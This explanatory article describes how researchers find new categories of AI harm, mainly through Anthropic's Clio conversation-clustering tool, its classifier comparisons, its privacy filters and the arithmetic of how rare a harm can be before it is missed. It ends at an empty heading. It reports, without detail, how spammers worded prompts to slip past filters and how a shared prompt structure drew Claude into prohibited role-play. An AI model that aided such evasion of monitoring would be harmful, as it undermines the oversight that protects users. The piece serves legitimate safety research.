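# Finding new categories of AI harm from usage data, threat reports and model-generated risks

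## Harm taxonomies and what counts as a new harm

Companies that build AI systems keep lists of the ways those systems can hurt people, and they train and test the systems against the lists. Such a list is a harm taxonomy: an organised set of harm categories, usually in two or more levels, with a definition for each. A typical one is CatQA, which Bhardwaj and colleagues published in 2024 and which *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) reproduces. It has 11 categories with five subcategories in each. Two of the 11 look like this:

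- Economic harm, divided into fraud involving money, theft of intellectual property, manipulation of markets, job scams and investment scams
- Privacy violation, divided into stealing data, surveillance, doxxing (publishing someone's private details), making deepfakes, and tracking a person's location

Definitions distinguish similar categories. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) sorts risks from 74 earlier documents into 7 domains and 24 subdomains. It classifies a false statement that a model produces by accident as "false or misleading information", but if someone spreads the same statement on purpose, it falls under disinformation, which is in another domain.

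Taxonomies usually include both risks and harms. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) defines a risk as the chance that something bad will happen and a harm as a setback that someone has suffered. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes them by marking each of its 21 entries as "anticipated" or "observed".

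### What developers do with the lists

One use of a harm taxonomy is writing safety training data. A developer who wants a chatbot to refuse to help with fraud needs examples of people asking for that help, and a language model can write thousands of them, one category at a time.

Developers also use taxonomies to build safety classifiers, which are separate models that read prompts or replies and flag harmful ones. *AprielGuard* (2025) describes a classifier trained entirely on model-written data, with 16 safety categories taken from an existing collection. One criterion for choosing the taxonomy was whether benchmark datasets were available. That is sensible engineering, but it makes a harm that has no dataset less likely to enter the next classifier.

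Harm taxonomies are also used to choose tests. *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools), crosses 8 sources of risk with 14 ways of failing and 10 kinds of harm to spread its test cases over the whole range. That allows 1,120 combinations, none of which includes a harm outside the ten. More generally, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), who deliberately try to make AI products misbehave as part of their work at Microsoft, write in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that safety benchmarks measure "preexisting notions of harm".

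The published recipe for *Shieldstral* (2026), another safety classifier, shows the gap clearly. Its developers defined 11 broad classes, with 73 categories at the lowest level. For each category, a language model receives a harmless text, that category as the target, and a neighbouring category. It rewrites the text so that the target harm is present and the neighbouring one is absent, then writes a yes/no question about each. If the target is physical violence and the neighbour is kidnapping, the new text might describe an assault, so the violence question is labelled "yes" and the kidnapping question "no". This procedure produced about 4.4 million training samples.

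Suppose a developer runs the same recipe over CatQA, asking a model for 1,000 texts in each of its 55 subcategories. None of the subcategories describes a chatbot that talks a lonely adult into dropping their friends. Because no instruction mentions this harm, the model won't set out to write about it, though a few of the 55,000 texts may touch on it by accident. Tests drawn from the same subcategories won't reveal the gap either.

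Operators give the *Shieldstral* classifier its question at the moment of use, so they can ask about anything. Its developers tested it on a separately designed taxonomy of 52 lowest-level categories, intended to include policies absent from training. It scored 91.3% on F1, a measure that combines how much harmful content a classifier catches with how often its alarms are right. A flexible classifier can therefore detect a harm missing from its training list rather well, but only if somebody has already thought of the harm and written a question about it.

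### Top-down and bottom-up lists

Experts, lawmakers or company policy staff choose the categories of a top-down taxonomy in advance. Weidinger and colleagues wrote a classic one, drawing on research in several fields, civil society analyses, news reports and their own experience. They finished in summer 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, and expected that they had missed some risks that would only become visible over time.

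The best argument for identifying harms by reasoning ahead is that some of them would be catastrophic. Slattery and colleagues have a subdomain for the use of AI to develop weapons or cause mass harm. Chat logs may contain attempts at this, but if no attack has succeeded, no log or complaint forum can contain the result. A list based only on observed harms couldn't include this one until an attack had succeeded.

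Researchers build bottom-up taxonomies by deriving the categories from collected evidence. The argument for this approach is that experts can list only the harms that occur to them, while people who use a product regularly run into others. Rowe and colleagues point out that assessments before release often cannot anticipate harms that emerge only in particular settings, over long periods, or when people use tools in unexpected ways.

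The line between top-down and bottom-up taxonomies is not always clear. Slattery and colleagues extracted 1,725 risks from documents before settling their categories, as a bottom-up approach would. But for discovering new harms, their taxonomy belongs with the top-down ones, because experts and institutions had already written those risks down.

### Three senses of "new"

A harm can be new in one sense but not in another. It is *new to the taxonomy* if no category in a named taxonomy covers it, even if it has occurred before. It is a *finer division* if it is a more specific category within one the taxonomy already lists. It is *newly arisen* if it did not occur before a change in AI systems or how people use them.

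Some people grieve when a company discontinues an AI companion, a chatbot they treat as a friend or partner. When OpenAI replaced its model GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users mourned the old model. Participants in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) expected to mourn an AI companion more than any other technology, and only a pet ranked higher. Rowe and colleagues found such grief in Reddit posts and report no direct equivalent in any expert taxonomy they reviewed.

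Is it new to the taxonomy? That depends on the taxonomy. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, have an entry for "vulnerability to product sunsetting", that is, for the danger that a company will withdraw the companion. Setting the grief against four lists gives four rather different results:

| Taxonomy | Closest entry | Does it cover the grief? |
|---|---|---|
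| CatQA | None of the 55 subcategories | No |
| Weidinger and colleagues | Overreliance on systems that seem human | Partly, at most |
| Slattery and colleagues | Overreliance, including "emotional or material dependence" | Partly; open to argument |
| Knox and colleagues | Vulnerability to product sunsetting | Yes |

In November 2025, almost a year before the Reddit study, Knox and colleagues named grief, depression and feelings of abandonment among the effects. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) had already discussed developers who let users become dependent on an assistant and then discontinue it. So Rowe and colleagues' finding may well hold for every taxonomy they reviewed, but it does not show that nobody had listed the harm.

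Judging by the third row of the table, the grief seems to be a finer division of the overreliance category, since it is arguably what emotional dependence becomes once the chatbot is gone. It still deserves its own entry because the remedies differ. A developer can prevent dependence by changing how the chatbot behaves, while a company can soften the grief by changing how it retires the product, for instance by giving notice and letting users export their chats. A test for overreliance would also cover only the chatbot's replies, not its shutdown date.

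Mourning for an artificial companion that a company has withdrawn is not a newly arisen harm. Knox and colleagues recall that the closure of the game Pet Society in 2013 set off protests from people who still cared for virtual pets in it, and that the end of repairs for Sony's AIBO robot dogs led to mourning ceremonies in Japan. In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) collected 30 disruptions of AI companions between February 2023 and May 2026, and found that expressions of anxiety, stress, suicidal feeling and grief rose on Reddit as the disruptions began. Unless users had lost their companion entirely, the researchers counted an event only if it had drawn a documented negative reaction. Their study is decent evidence that the harm now recurs, but it can't show when the harm began because they searched only for events from November 2022 onwards. A narrower harm, mourning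 for something that held long personal conversations with its user, has plausibly arisen with chatbots.

### The crosswalk and its weaknesses

The table above is a small crosswalk, the usual way to test whether a category is new. In a full crosswalk, researchers compare two taxonomies node by node and mark each category as covered, partly covered or not covered. Ideally, two people mark the categories separately and then settle their disagreements.

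To find new harms, the coders must look for each category of the new taxonomy in the old one. If they look for each old category in the new taxonomy, they learn instead whether the new one has missed anything. Rowe and colleagues ran their node-by-node comparison with the MIT AI Risk Repository in this second direction, from the old list to the new.

A crosswalk's result also depends on which taxonomy the researchers choose for comparison, since a narrower taxonomy makes more categories look new. Slattery and colleagues found that existing frameworks covered an average of 8 of the 24 subdomains in the Slattery taxonomy, with a range from 1 to 20. Only 7% of the frameworks covered risks that arise when several AI systems interact, so a harm of that kind would look new when compared with any of the other 93%.

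Broad categories cause the opposite error, because a coder can count almost any harm as "covered". The Repository has a subdomain for AI systems that fail to perform reliably, and nearly every malfunction fits that description. *DANGERLENS* (2026) maps the categories of other safety benchmarks onto eight dimensions, and several finer categories can land in the same one. These dimensions are convenient for averaging test results but a poor guide to novelty, because a harm can fit one of them even if nobody has ever tested for it. Slattery and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not formally tested whether outsiders can reliably sort novel risks with their scheme. Deciding that a harm is covered takes judgement, and the decision is more credible when the coders publish their reasons and try more than one taxonomy.

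### Grouping texts by meaning

Bottom-up work often begins with more text than anyone can read, so researchers need a way to group it. Many start with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and a trained model produces it in such a way that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers. Two are enough for a toy example with six conversations:

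| | What the user wrote about | Embedding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixing a bug in a script | (1, 1) |
| 2 | Understanding an error message | (2, 1) |
| 3 | Writing a database query | (1, 2) |
| 4 | A companion that feels different since an update | (8, 8) |
| 5 | Missing the old version of a chatbot | (9, 8) |
| 6 | Saving chats before a companion app closes | (8, 9) |

The k-means algorithm divides embeddings into k clusters, where the researcher chooses k. Suppose k is 2 and the cluster centres happen to start on conversations 1 and 2. Each conversation joins the nearer centre, so 1 and 3 form one cluster and 2, 4, 5 and 6 form the other. The algorithm then moves each centre to the average position of its members, here (1, 1.5) and (6.75, 6.5). Conversation 2 is now nearer to (1, 1.5), so it switches clusters. The centres move again, no conversation switches, and the algorithm stops with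 the programming conversations in one cluster and the companion conversations in the other.

A person or a language model still has to read samples from each cluster, describe what they share and decide whether any of it is harmful, because the algorithm neither names the clusters nor detects harm. Conversation 6 might be a purely practical question, but it is grouped with a grieving user's conversation because the two share a topic. Clusters can still show a reader where to look for harm. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community, found one cluster of posts about coping with model updates and loss.

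### Four kinds of evidence

Conversations between users and AI systems are the most direct source for finding new harms. Anthropic's tool Clio, for example, groups similar conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. Conversation logs record what people asked for and what they got, but seldom what happened afterwards, and they leave out people who were harmed but weren't users.

Public complaints can fill some of that gap, since people describe consequences in their own words and the posts are dated. But they contain only what someone noticed and chose to share. Threat reports come from investigators who look for people misusing a system. They describe real cases in detail, but cover only the misuse that the investigators caught.

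Language models can also write lists of risks. Because these risks need not have occurred, a list can include rare catastrophes that the other three kinds of evidence miss, but it can show at most that a risk is new to a taxonomy or divides an old category more finely. To establish that a harm has newly arisen, researchers have to find dated cases and then look for earlier ones.

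## Clio: clustering conversations with Claude

Anthropic built Clio to find out what people do with Claude without anyone having to read their conversations. Claude models summarise the conversations, name groups of similar ones and sort the groups into a hierarchy that an analyst can browse. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the method in detail and includes most of the prompts.

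Anthropic designed Clio to help analysts discover "unknown unknowns", meaning risks or uses that the company had not anticipated. Analysts don't need to start with a list of harms, so in principle they can use Clio to find one that is missing from every existing taxonomy. Whether this works in practice depends on how much information about an unfamiliar harm remains after Clio processes the conversations.

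### One conversation, step by step

WildChat is a public dataset of a million conversations that researchers collected by offering people free use of two OpenAI models. In one conversation, a user asks for a caption for a social media video about why small local businesses should use video marketing. Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on the dataset and published the results for this request at several stages of the process.

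Clio first extracts facets, which are attributes of a conversation. A simple program can compute some of them, such as the number of turns. For others, a model answers a question about the conversation. The facet that matters here is the user's overall request. Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap model, describes it in at most two sentences, leaving out names and other identifying details. The model is prompted to assume neither good nor bad faith and to be specific about anything harmful.

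For the caption, the model wrote that the user wanted a social media post about the benefits of digital marketing for small businesses, when the original topic was video marketing. The error is harmless here, but the clustering uses only the summary, so later steps can't restore details that the summary loses.

The second step turns the summary into an embedding of 768 numbers. Because the summary describes a request, the embedding places the conversation near other requests for captions. If the analysts had asked about the user's prompting style instead, the embedding would have placed the same conversation near different ones. The similarities Clio can find therefore depend on the question the analysts choose.

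Next, k-means divides the embeddings into clusters, as in the six-conversation toy example, but k can be many thousands. Anthropic keeps the exact values secret because people planning abuse could use them to work out how much activity would be too little to show up as a separate cluster. Tamkin and colleagues found that types of conversation blend into one another rather than forming clear groups, so some of the boundaries k-means draws between clusters are inevitably arbitrary.

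A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then writes a name of at most ten words and a two-sentence description for each cluster. It receives 50 random summaries from the cluster and the 50 closest summaries from outside it, to help it write a name that distinguishes the two groups. The caption request ended up in the cluster "Create engaging social media captions for diverse topics".

Thousands of names are still too many to read, so Clio builds a hierarchy. It embeds the names and descriptions and uses k-means to group them into neighbourhoods of about 40 clusters. Claude proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood, removes duplicates, assigns every cluster to the category that fits it best, and renames each category to match its contents. Clio repeats these steps until the top level has few enough categories.

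The target number of categories shrinks by a constant ratio from one level to the next. With L levels, n_base clusters at the bottom and n_top at the top, the ratio is

(n_top / n_base)^(1/(L − 1))

With three levels, 1,000 clusters at the bottom and 10 at the top, this ratio is (10/1,000)^(1/2), or one tenth, so the middle level should have about 100 clusters. In WildChat, Clio grouped the caption cluster under "Create and optimize diverse social media content across platforms", and grouped that under "Develop digital marketing strategies and content for diverse business needs".

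The last step is an interactive map. The UMAP algorithm reduces the 768 numbers for each conversation to two, which set its position on the map. Analysts can zoom in, or colour the clusters by another facet such as language, rate of growth or a safety score. They can also browse the hierarchy as a tree. With a public dataset, they can open the original conversations. With conversations from Claude's users, most staff can see only clusters that have passed filters for private details and small groups.

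The top-level label for the caption would also fit a business plan or a price list. Something strange and harmful would probably appear only in the lowest-level clusters, and only if the summaries had kept the details that made it strange.

### Cost

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81. Facet extraction accounts for $45.00 of that because Claude 3 Haiku has to process every conversation, at an assumed average of 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) each. Naming about 1,000 clusters costs $3.75, and building the hierarchy costs $0.06.

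These figures cover only the fees for running Claude. Processing a million conversations costs less than $500, so a company could repeat the exercise every week, and it would probably spend more on wages for the people who study the clusters.

### What the accuracy tests measured

Tamkin and colleagues first checked the stages by hand. Reviewers judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate. Most inaccurate summaries involved long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some requests and tended to keep the more harmful ones. About 3% of conversations did not clearly belong to their cluster.

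Cluster titles were accurate 99% of the time for ordinary conversations and 96% of the time for conversations that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. In the flagged group, the most common fault was that the title described the type of harm too generically, which is a problem for anyone looking for new harms.

The main test covered Clio's whole process. The researchers chose 20 broad topics, such as financial planning and theological questions. Claude divided these into narrower topics, wrote opening messages in 15 languages and continued the conversations, which produced 19,476 synthetic chats. Clio summarised and clustered the chats without access to the topics. The researchers then supplied the list of 20, and Clio assigned each cluster to the topic that fitted best. This matched the original topic for 94% of the chats, compared with 5% expected from random guessing. Accuracy was above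 92% in every language.

On a second set of 19,488 chats about 18 harmful topics, accuracy fell to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of the drop to Claude's evasiveness about such material, which also made the synthetic chats worse. They attribute another part to overlap between topics, such as fringe conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice.

This is good evidence that Clio can sort conversations into familiar topics, but much weaker evidence that it can discover new ones, because the researchers supplied every correct answer before the final step. The topics were also large, averaging nearly 1,000 chats each. A harm that occurs in 50 of every million conversations would appear about once in a dataset of this size. The test doesn't show whether Clio can find a rare category that nobody planted.

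Tamkin and colleagues also let Clio create its own top-level categories, which is closer to the task of finding new kinds of harm. Most of the categories were sensible. The one that received the most requests about academic cheating was "assist with academic cheating and avoiding detection". However, a significant share of the questions about geopolitics went into "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". An analyst could easily miss a new harm under a label like that.

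For a more direct test, researchers could add 50 conversations about an unusual harm to 100,000 ordinary ones, give the resulting map to analysts who don't know what to look for, and count how many notice the harm. Tamkin and colleagues report no such experiment.

### Abuse spread over many accounts

For safety work, Anthropic switches off some of Clio's privacy filters, and a small authorised team can trace a suspicious cluster back to the accounts behind it. Tamkin and colleagues describe three cases in which Anthropic removed accounts after tracing clusters this way.

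The clearest example is a spam network. Clio grouped conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Website owners use such keywords to rank higher in search results, and asking for them breaks no rule. But the team investigated the accounts and concluded that they were automated and working together, which Anthropic forbids. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), the blog post that accompanied the paper, dates the discovery to late September.

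Platformer's *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats*, a newsletter article based on interviews with the Clio team, reports that the network appeared on the map as an island, apart from the popular uses of Claude. The spammers had apparently worded their prompts to slip past Anthropic's usual filters. Those filters included lists of spammers' keywords and classifiers trained to recognise spam, so Anthropic was looking for spam before Clio found this network.

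In another case, many accounts used the same complex prompt structure to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic bans explicit content but doesn't usually remove an account for a single violation. It removed these accounts because they were coordinated. The remaining case began with heavy traffic from several accounts, whose owners turned out to be reselling access to Claude without permission.

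Clio groups requests by meaning, so it can catch spam that a filter searching for particular strings would miss once spammers change their wording. Tamkin and colleagues report that several of these operations used formats that would have escaped simple string matching. A classifier that judges one conversation at a time would also have found nothing to flag in the keyword requests.

In all three cases, Clio produced a lead, and people then determined what the accounts were doing. Anthropic did not automatically ban accounts based on a cluster.

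### A product launch and an election

Anthropic also ran Clio when it expected surprises. In October 2024 it released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer by itself, for instance by clicking buttons on websites. Staff had tested this ability beforehand, but they assumed they could not foresee every way people would misuse it, so they ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which Claude was operating a computer.

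Tamkin and colleagues say the results helped the company refine its safeguards, understand the harms better and act against some accounts, but they don't name a harm that Clio revealed. The company told Platformer that Clio was identifying capabilities that might not have been apparent in testing before the launch, but it gave no example.

For the US elections of November 2024, Claude first picked out conversations even loosely related to American politics. Clio clustered these, and staff read the clusters to look for emerging harms. Many clusters were harmless, such as explanations of the political system. Others led to further Clio runs, some manual review and the removal of accounts. Most of the activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaign work, such as writing campaign material. The company's Usage Policy already prohibited using Claude for political campaigning.

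As the election project shows, an analyst can steer Clio towards a subject without specifying a harm. This approach still depends on someone guessing where trouble might occur. Screening for conversations about politics would not have revealed the keyword spam, for example.

### Where Clio and the classifiers disagree

Clio can also help find gaps in a company's defences. Tamkin and colleagues took 500,000 conversations from late October and early November 2024 and had Claude give each a concern score, from 1 for a completely harmless chat to 5 for something like an explicit threat of violence. For each cluster, they compared the average score with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged.

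The correlation between clusters' average concern scores and the share of each cluster that the classifiers flagged was r = 0.71, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. The two methods agreed broadly but far from completely. Their disagreements can point to classifier errors. If a cluster has an average concern score of 4 but the classifiers flag only 5% of it, they may be missing something harmful. They may be flagging harmless conversations if a cluster scores near 1 but gets many flags.

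The classifiers wrongly flagged conversations about several ordinary activities. They flagged people who wanted advice on their own CVs, perhaps because CVs are full of personal information, and programmers who asked about security or networks. They also flagged Dungeons & Dragons players, whose notes on weapons, hit points and damage can resemble plans for violence.

The classifiers often failed to flag requests to translate sexually explicit content, although Anthropic's rules forbid such translations. They flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sex and violence, and 31% in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. Claude may have refused requests that the classifiers missed, so users did not necessarily obtain the material.

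The comparison treats Claude's concern scores as the truth. This has some support, since the scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 with human judgements on 200 conversations. But a harm that both methods miss produces no disagreement. In the earlier example of a chatbot that talks a lonely adult into dropping their friends, the user has asked for company, the tone is warm, and nothing resembles a threat. If Claude scores such conversations at 1 and the classifiers don't flag them, both methods rate the cluster as harmless.

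### New patterns under old rules

Comparing Clio's published findings with Anthropic's Usage Policy and related terms helps test the claim about unknown unknowns. These rules are the obvious choice for the comparison because the company enforced them.

| Finding | Rule that already existed | What Clio added |
|---|---|---|
| Search-engine spam | Ban on coordinated abuse | A pattern visible only across accounts |
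| Automated explicit role-play | Bans on explicit content and coordinated abuse | A prompt structure common to many accounts |
| Resold access | Ban on unauthorised resale | The accounts responsible |
| Election campaigning | Ban on political campaigning | Clusters of prohibited activity |
| Translated explicit content | Ban on explicit content | A gap in the classifiers |

None of the five was new to this list. Keyword spam from a network of free chatbot accounts is probably a subtype of coordinated abuse. Reselling chatbot access is arguably a newly arisen harm, since nobody could do it before companies sold access, but Anthropic had banned it before Clio found the accounts. On the published evidence, Clio is better at finding new patterns within known categories than at finding new categories.

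A taxonomy of harmful texts could easily omit the spam network, since none of the network's texts was harmful alone. This is an argument for including patterns of behaviour in harm taxonomies, and Clio's cases support it fairly well. However, Anthropic already had classifiers for spam and a rule against coordination, so the spam was not an unknown unknown for the company.

Tamkin and colleagues could fairly object that they never set out to build a taxonomy. They write that their safety section gives examples of how Clio has helped and doesn't classify every harm. Anthropic also keeps some results confidential, including those from business customers' traffic, so it may have found new categories that it hasn't published. The paper's definition of unknown unknowns also includes unexpected uses as well as risks. Clio has done well by that standard, finding clusters on dream interpretation,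 crossword hints and counting the r's in "strawberry". Deep Ganguli, who leads the team behind Clio, told Platformer that scrolling through the clusters makes you marvel at what people use Claude for.

The researchers regard Clio's output as a source of leads that need checking before anyone makes a decision, which is a more modest purpose than the phrase "unknown unknowns" suggests. They also say that Clio can't prove a behaviour is absent, and that companies should use it alongside surveys, qualitative research and studies of real-world effects.

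One reason is that a conversation is poor evidence of intent. A user can hide a harmful purpose, or divide a task into innocent-looking requests and send them to different companies' models. The keyword spam was detectable because it was repetitive, but a careful individual with the same aim would look like any other blogger.

Like other studies of chat logs, Clio misses most of what happens after a conversation. It could show that accounts were requesting keywords, but not whether the resulting pages rose in search rankings or whom they misled. This limitation is more serious for harms that consist mainly of consequences, such as losing money after bad financial advice. Clio would put the conversation containing that advice in a cluster about investments, along with those in which the advice was good. Clio can also miss rare behaviour, because it needs many similar conversations to form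 a cluster.

### Clio since its launch

Anthropic's later publications are the natural place to look for any new category Clio might have found after 2024. In February 2025, *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, described a second tool that works beside Clio. Clio looks for patterns across many users, while hierarchical summarization usually examines one user in depth. A model summarises each interaction, then summarises the summaries to describe what the user is doing overall.

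The second tool looks for harms on a list, but it is also prompted to flag obviously harmful activity that the list does not precisely describe. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the list hadn't explicitly covered. This is closer to a new category than anything in the Clio paper, but it is new only to that list, and Slattery and colleagues' subdomain for weapons and mass harm would cover at least part of it.

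Sumers and colleagues also report that, excluding known red-teamers, the most harmful use they had seen of Claude's ability to operate computers was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. Anthropic had anticipated this harm before launch. Its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) recounts that testing had shown the feature could increase the production and spread of spam, and that staff built new detection methods in response.

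The company's investigators continued to use Clio in 2025. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) lists it among the techniques used in several cases, including one involving a commercial operation that ran more than 100 fake social media accounts. The report credits Clio, hierarchical summarization and classifiers together, so readers can't tell which of them, if any, produced the first lead. By August 2025, Anthropic was also using research with Clio, for instance on the emotional effects of using Claude, to inform its safeguards. A separate study looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations.

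In August 2026 Anthropic renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. Anthropic (2026) also reported that three outside groups had used it that spring, each on about 250,000 conversations. A Stanford laboratory studied how people divide work with Claude, an Oxford laboratory studied how they feel while using it, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how much time it saves programmers. None of the groups was looking for new harms, but some of their clusters showed people breaking Anthropic's rules. Anthropic passes such clusters to its Safeguards team as standard practice.

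Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), its guidance for these researchers, warns that Clio can exaggerate harms, which the 2024 paper did not spell out. It traces this partly to the naming prompts, which tell Claude to describe harmful behaviour clearly and to prefer clusters that do so. The prompts help analysts catch real harms but also produce false alarms. Clio may label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice", or agreement with a user "uncritical sycophancy".

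A badly worded facet can also produce misleading results. If a researcher asks what Claude did wrong in each conversation and provides no way to answer "nothing", Claude will find a fault in every one, and Clio will cluster the faults. Anthropic removed one of the Oxford group's facets because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had produced misleading descriptions. Such mistakes are hard to catch when nobody can read the underlying conversations. The outside groups tested their questions on WildChat first, but people use WildChat more than Claude for casual and creative purposes, and some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude conversations.

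A cluster with an unfamiliar and alarming title may be a new harm, or it may be a product of the question Claude was asked. The published accuracy figures don't show which, because they cover facets that describe a conversation's topic. Anthropic warns researchers not to cite them for facets that require Claude to judge its own behaviour or a user's emotions. The size of a cluster also doesn't show how common a harm is, because two runs on the same data divide it differently, and each conversation goes into only one cluster even though roughly 10% cover several topics. Anthropic recommends classifiers with fixed categories for measuring how often something happens.

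An analyst who thinks Clio has revealed a new harm should first run Clio again with a neutral question and an option for "nothing notable", and check that roughly the same cluster reappears. Someone with permission should then read a sample of the conversations and compare their contents, not just the cluster's title, with the existing taxonomies.

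## How privacy protection and rarity limit discovery

The filters that keep private details from most of Clio's analysts discard small clusters and obscure unusual details. They can therefore also hide harms, including those that nobody has listed yet, which may well be both rare and unusual.

### Four layers of protection

Tamkin and colleagues define private information broadly. It covers anything that could identify a person, and also anything that could identify a small group, such as a 15-person business or a village of 100 people. Clio has four layers to keep such information out of its results:

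1. When Claude summarises a conversation, it leaves out personal details and all proper nouns.
2. Clio discards every cluster that has too few conversations or comes from too few accounts.
3. When Claude names and describes a cluster, it again leaves out private information.
4. A model reads the finished descriptions, and Clio removes any cluster whose description still contains private information.

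Even the first layer can hide a harm. Suppose 30 people ask Claude for insulting messages about the same local teacher. Without the teacher's name, their summaries look like any other requests for insults. K-means then has no basis for grouping these 30 together, and a campaign against one person looks like unrelated requests. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the privacy measures may hide some important clusters, including discussions of some public figures and organisations.

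To test the layers, a language model rated the privacy of 5,000 conversations at three stages. On its scale, 1 means that the text could identify an individual, 3 that it might narrow the search to a few thousand people, and 5 that it identifies nobody. About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries after the first layer. Almost all the cluster descriptions scored 5, and the rest scored 4.

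The researchers also tested this automated auditor on 1,237 cluster descriptions, after adding fictional private details to about half of them. It classified 98% correctly. This is good evidence that Clio seldom reveals private information by accident, but the test did not cover deliberate attempts to extract it.

### Safety work without two of the layers

For safety work, Anthropic switches off the minimum cluster size and the final audit, and instead restricts access to a few authorised staff.

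Tamkin and colleagues explain that this lets staff find and act against accounts that break the rules. Both the minimum cluster size and the audit would hinder that work. The minimum size would discard a cluster from three accounts, however many conversations they had held, and the audit would remove a cluster whose description identified the company that fraudsters were imitating. A rare harm would also form a small cluster, if any, so the minimum size would remove it along with the private information that the minimum is meant to protect.

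Anthropic therefore has two versions of Clio's results, and the one outsiders may see is worse at showing rare harms. For the three outside studies in 2026, Anthropic also reviewed each cluster by hand and redacted or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of them. It withheld descriptions of misuse that revealed how users had got around its safeguards. That precaution is reasonable, but a search for new harms might find new ways of evading safeguards, and outsiders wouldn't see those descriptions. If Anthropic reports finding a rare new harm, or finding none, outsiders can't easily check.

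### How rare is too rare?

Some arithmetic shows how much a minimum size matters. If a harm occurs in a share p of conversations and an analyst takes a random sample of n, the number of harmful conversations in the sample roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of counts of rare, independent events. Its mean is λ = np. The chance of finding at least m harmful conversations is

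P(X ≥ m) = 1 − Σ e^(−λ) λ^i / i!, summed over i from 0 to m − 1

Tamkin and colleagues don't give Clio's minimum, so the last two columns of the table use an assumed value of 10. They show the sample an analyst would need for a 95% chance of reaching that minimum, and what the sample would cost at Clio's published rate.

| How often the harm occurs | Expected number in 100,000 | Chance of at least 10 | Sample for a 95% chance | Cost |
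|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | Almost certain | 15,700 | $8 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 54% | 157,000 | $77 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 1 in 9 million | 1.57 million | $770 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | Practically zero | 15.7 million | $7,700 |

In the third row, an analyst who runs Clio on 100,000 conversations has essentially no chance of seeing a harm that occurs once in 100,000. Processing enough conversations for a 95% chance would cost about $770, which is very little for a large AI company. Rarity alone is therefore a poor excuse for missing such a harm if the company has enough conversations and is willing to process them.

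The calculation is optimistic in treating the conversations as independent. One troubled user might have 20 of the harmful ones. Clio also requires a minimum number of accounts, so those 20 would not pass, even though they might describe the most serious case in the sample.

### Ten conversations in a larger cluster

Reaching the minimum is not enough, because k-means also has to put the harmful conversations in the same cluster. Tamkin and colleagues warn that their method can group rare, outlying topics badly. Their cost estimate assumes an average of 100 conversations per cluster. At that size, k-means may well put ten conversations about a new harm in a larger cluster on a similar subject.

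Suppose all ten harmful conversations end up in a cluster with 90 ordinary ones about loneliness. Claude reads 50 random summaries from the cluster before naming it, and about five of them will describe the harm. The prompt asks for a name that reflects most of the summaries, so Claude will probably call the cluster something like "Offer advice on coping with loneliness", and an analyst will have no reason to look inside. Switching off the minimum cluster size for safety work doesn't solve this problem.

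A larger sample helps if the average cluster stays the same size. In 10 million conversations, a harm that occurs once in 100,000 would appear about 100 times, enough to fill an average cluster. The run would cost about $4,900 and produce about 100,000 clusters, so the analyst would need another way to decide which to read.

Screening the conversations first, as Anthropic did for the US elections, is an easier remedy. If a screen keeps 1% of the conversations but all of the harmful ones, the harm becomes 100 times as common in the data that k-means clusters. To design the screen, someone still has to guess where the harm might be.

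### A mathematical guarantee

Clio's privacy layers depend on language models following instructions, and nobody can prove that they always will. Tamkin and colleagues considered differential privacy, a stronger protection, but thought it difficult to apply to a tool that produces rich written descriptions. In *URANIA*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) built a tool of this kind that uses differential privacy.

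Differential privacy limits how much any one conversation can affect what a tool publishes. The tool adds random noise to its calculations, so the same data can produce different results. Let M be the tool, x and x′ two datasets that differ by one conversation, and E any set of possible results. M is differentially private if

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

whichever of the two datasets comes first. A smaller ε means stricter privacy, and δ is a small allowance for failure.

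Suppose a baker tells a chatbot about going bankrupt, and that without this conversation the published results would have a 1% chance of mentioning a bankrupt bakery. If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, including the conversation can multiply that chance by at most e, or about 2.7, raising it to 2.7%. A reader who sees a bankrupt bakery in the results therefore learns little about whether the baker's conversation was in the data.

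The same inequality limits discovery. A differentially private tool can't reliably report a harm that occurs in only one conversation unless it also reports that harm fairly often when it is absent. The limit is much weaker for a harm that occurs in ten conversations. Applying the inequality ten times gives a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, so the guarantee would allow a tool to find the harm. Whether a real tool finds it depends on where the tool adds noise.

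### How Urania works

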